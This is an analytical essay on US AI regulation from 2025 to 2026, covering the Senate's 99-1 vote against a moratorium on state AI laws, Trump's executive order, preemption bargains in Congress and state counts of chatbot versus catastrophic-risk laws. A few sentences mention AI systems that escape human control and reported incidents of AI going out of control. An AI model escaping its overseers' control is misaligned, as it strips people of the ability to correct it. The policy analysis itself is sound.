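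The deal lasted about a day. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said it "does nothing to protect kids or consumers". *Senate drops plan to ban state AI laws* describes a furious backlash on the populist right, led by Steve Bannon and the lawyer Mike Davis. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, telling MeriTalk that the wording could let big technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She then joined Cantwell and two other senators in proposing an amendment to remove the whole ban. The amendment passed 99 to 1 on 1 July.

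The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz also voted to remove the ban once it was clearly going to fail. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

Child safety was one of several reasons the Senate voted to strike the AI moratorium. The 19th (2025) names parent advocates among the moratorium's critics, and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas welcomed the vote as a way to protect children. But the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, which gives Cantwell's side, discusses robocalls, deepfakes and broadband money and never mentions children. Senators also had public worry about AI to consider. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, describes an April 2025 poll in which 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought AI would threaten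 the future of humanity. Majorities of both parties wanted strict regulation.

Child safety probably had the most influence in the final two days, when Blackburn gave it as one of her main reasons for leaving the deal, though the backlash from Bannon and Davis may have mattered as much. The vote came before the Raine lawsuit and the Senate hearing, so parents' groups were drawing mainly on years of argument over social media.

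Whatever the senators' reasons, the vote protected state AI laws on every subject. California passed the first state law on catastrophic risk that September, and New York followed with the RAISE Act in December. If Cruz's version had become law, both states would have had to choose between enforcing such laws and receiving broadband money. The child-safety campaigners helped these laws, but the states might well have given up the money and enforced them anyway.

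Blackburn defended the states conditionally, saying that Congress couldn't block their laws until it had passed the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law. The White House could see from this what it might offer her.

### What Trump's order exempted

In November 2025 the White House circulated a draft executive order against state AI laws. It delayed the order after the draft appeared in the news and met opposition in Congress, including from Republicans (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Tech Policy Press reports that the version Trump signed on 11 December added an exemption for child-safety laws, certain data-centre laws and states' own use of AI.

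The exemption is narrower than it sounds. The table compares how the parts of the order treat the two kinds of law (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025).

| Part of the order | Child-safety laws | Laws on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| A task force to challenge state AI laws in court | No exemption | No exemption |
| Loss of some federal funding for states with "onerous" laws | No exemption | No exemption |
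| A possible federal reporting standard that would override state rules | No exemption, but probably little effect | No exemption, and reporting is a central duty |
| A recommendation to Congress for a law overriding state AI laws | Exempt | No exemption |

The executive order exempts child-safety laws from preemption only in its recommendation to Congress, although the law firm ZwillGen (2025) describes the exemption as applying to federal preemption efforts in general. The Center for American Progress' *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* is therefore right that the order itself does not keep the administration's promise to leave child-safety laws alone.

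In December 2025, the administration favoured child-safety laws and left laws on catastrophic risk open to override. David Sacks said the administration would not go after child-safety laws but would push back on "the most onerous examples of state regulations", as quoted in Fenwick's *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*. That promise may still protect child-safety laws better than the order's wording does, and suing a state for protecting teenagers would also look bad. Laws on catastrophic risk had no such promise, and the order told the Commerce Department to look for laws that unconstitutionally force developers to disclose or report information.

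### The bargains of 2026

In 2026 some proposals for federal preemption offered new protection for children, while others offered new rules on dangerous AI.

| Proposal | State laws it would block | What it offered in return |
|---|---|---|
| White House talks with senators, June | AI laws, for three years | The Kids Online Safety Act, age verification, and the NO FAKES Act on digital copies of people |
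| House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, June | Laws "targeting the development of AI models", for three years | Duties on large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks |
| Senate draft, September | State AI laws | A duty of care for AI companies, and federal power to block unsafe models |

According to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026), Blackburn, who had led the 2025 revolt, was now leading the work on the White House package. This was consistent with what she had said in 2025, but it would have deprived people worried about catastrophe of an important ally. The package offered them no replacement for the state laws they would lose.

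The arithmetic of such a bargain resembles Riker's account of the Powell amendment. Suppose that 45 of 100 senators want to block state AI laws, while 35 oppose doing so mainly to protect children and 20 mainly because of catastrophic risk. A bill that only blocks state laws gets 45 votes. If its sponsors add a federal child-safety law, they can reach the 60 votes that most bills need by winning over only 15 of the 35. The 20 senators concerned about catastrophic risk then lose, even though no one has changed their mind about that risk.

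A sponsor could also make the opposite bargain, offering strong federal rules on catastrophe to try to win 15 of the 20 instead, and leaving the children's campaigners to defend state law alone. Obernolte and Trahan's draft, described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, was closer to such an offer. A state law about selling chatbots to minors might have survived it, because such a law regulates a product more than the development of a model. The RAISE Act would have been a much clearer target. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group still thought the federal duties were too weak to make up for the loss of state laws.

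The Senate draft went further. It would let the federal government block unsafe models, a power that no state law on catastrophic risk had given regulators at the time (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Overriding state law in exchange for this power might reduce the risk of catastrophe, provided the government actually used it.

Congress made more progress on child safety than on AI safety. By mid-July the House had passed a bipartisan package on children's online safety (Miller, 2026, *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety*). Senators' bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

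Rijo (2026) writes in *Democrats win Congress* that the November election then upended Republican plans for preemption. The election did not end the idea of preemption, since Trahan, a Democrat, had accepted a three-year ban in her own draft.

### How many laws of each kind?

States now pass far more laws on companion chatbots than on catastrophic risk. The counts depend on what the researchers include.

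| States that passed a law on | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | 2 | 10 or 14 |
| Catastrophic risk from advanced AI | 2 | 1 |

The higher figure for 2026 comes from Tech Policy Press (2026), which counted six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control that had passed companion-chatbot "or similar" laws by mid-year. The lower figure comes from *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), which counted 12 states with such laws by September. Two of them, California and New York, passed theirs in 2025.

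Chatbot laws are an imperfect measure of child-safety laws. In two of those 12 states, New York and Rhode Island, the laws gave minors no special protection. Both counts also omit later measures. In September, California passed limits on chatbot sessions as part of a package for children (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). In October, New York banned certain chatbot behaviour with children, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

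On these figures, the share of laws that concerned catastrophe fell from half in 2025 to between 7% and 9% in 2026, but the number of states with such a law rose from two to three. The newest law, in Illinois, is in one respect the strictest, because it requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year, which neither California nor New York had done (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

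Child safety and catastrophic risk are both small parts of state AI law. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 state AI bills in 2025, of which 144 became law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) classed 3.8% of that year's state AI bills as about chatbots and 2.9% as about frontier or foundation models. Chatbot bills surged afterwards, and the Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* lists nearly 126 of them in 37 states.

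The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) counts one federal AI law affecting private companies from 2023 to 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The act deals with intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI fakes, and protects adults as well as children. Congress passed no law on catastrophic risk in those years.

### Passing the easy law

One reading of these counts is that legislators deal with AI by passing the law nobody wants to oppose. A state legislature that meets for a few months may have time for only one or two AI bills. After a vote on chatbots, legislators can tell voters that they have stood up to AI companies. Tobey and colleagues found that all 12 chatbot laws require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to respond when users mention suicide or self-harm. These requirements do not prevent a company from training a model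 it cannot control.

Republican-controlled states have been at least as active as Democratic ones on chatbots, but all three states with laws on catastrophic risk are run by Democrats. This is some evidence that child-safety laws don't lead to rules on catastrophic risk. If Republican legislators saw chatbot laws as a first step, some of them should eventually pass laws on catastrophic risk too.

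However, state laws haven't followed the timing we would expect if child-safety laws crowded out rules on catastrophic risk. Illinois passed its audit requirement by an overwhelming margin in the busiest year yet for chatbot laws. Advocates had failed to get such audits into the earlier laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The Illinois bill also passed despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that OpenAI endorsed the bill.

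California is a second counterexample. Eight days after Newsom signed the children's package, CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that he had ordered new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's next steps towards mandatory standards. Newsom was responding to incidents in which AI systems had gone out of control, so the children's laws probably did not cause the order, but they did not prevent it either.

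### Building on the easy law

Child-safety laws may instead give regulators tools they can later use on larger dangers. Connecticut's law is the closest example. It forbids companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. To comply, a company has to consider what its system could do as well as what it has done. A legislature could apply the same reasoning to a model that might help someone build a biological weapon.

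Most of the other duties would be harder to extend to catastrophic risk. An age check is no use against a system that escapes human control. Michigan's SB 760, which passed the state senate in April, does not include risk assessments, independent audits or testing, which are all categories in the Future of Privacy Forum's tracker. Chatbot laws also generally apply when a company offers a product to the public, so they may not cover a company's most dangerous model if the company uses it only internally.

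Court rulings on child safety may extend to catastrophic risk more easily than statutes. If courts hold companies liable for foreseeable harm to a teenager, lawyers could use the same principle after an AI-assisted cyberattack. But damages are a poor remedy for a catastrophe that kills the people who could sue or bankrupts the company, so liability would mainly help by making companies more careful beforehand.

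In September 2026 Florida, which Republicans control, went beyond regulating chatbots and sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Florida was not among the 12 states listed as having chatbot laws or the three listed as having laws on catastrophic risk, so counting statutes can miss attempts to restrain AI development.

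### Evidence that would separate the two readings

A simple comparison of states slightly favours the view that child-safety laws help rules on catastrophic risk pass rather than crowd them out. Of the 12 states with chatbot laws in September, two (17%), California and New York, also had a law on catastrophic risk. Of the other 38, only Illinois (3%) did. But California and New York are large, Democratic and home to many technology companies, so they might have passed the two kinds of law for unrelated reasons.

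A more informative test would compare states where a chatbot bill narrowly passed with similar states where one narrowly failed. If the states that passed one were later less likely to adopt rules on catastrophic risk, that would suggest crowding out. Researchers could also check whether sponsors of chatbot bills went on to support rules on catastrophic risk. It is too early for either test, because most of the chatbot laws are less than a year old and nine of the 12 take effect in 2027.

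The coming legislative sessions should help show whether party control explains the gap between the two counts. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won full control of six more states and now have 30 governors. If those states pass chatbot laws but no rules on advanced AI, party control will be a less convincing explanation.

An experiment could test whether a child-safety law leads voters to think that AI has been dealt with. Researchers would tell a random half of the participants that their state had just restricted chatbots for children, then ask everyone whether the state should require audits of the most powerful models. Lower support among those told about the restrictions would be evidence of crowding out, and higher support would suggest that a child-safety law makes people want further regulation of AI.

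Another offer like the one in June 2026 would be a harder test of whether children's advocates are allies of the AI safety movement or only happen to share an opponent with it. If Congress offered to pass the Kids Online Safety Act in exchange for overriding the laws of California, New York and Illinois, the advocates would have to choose between the Act and those laws.
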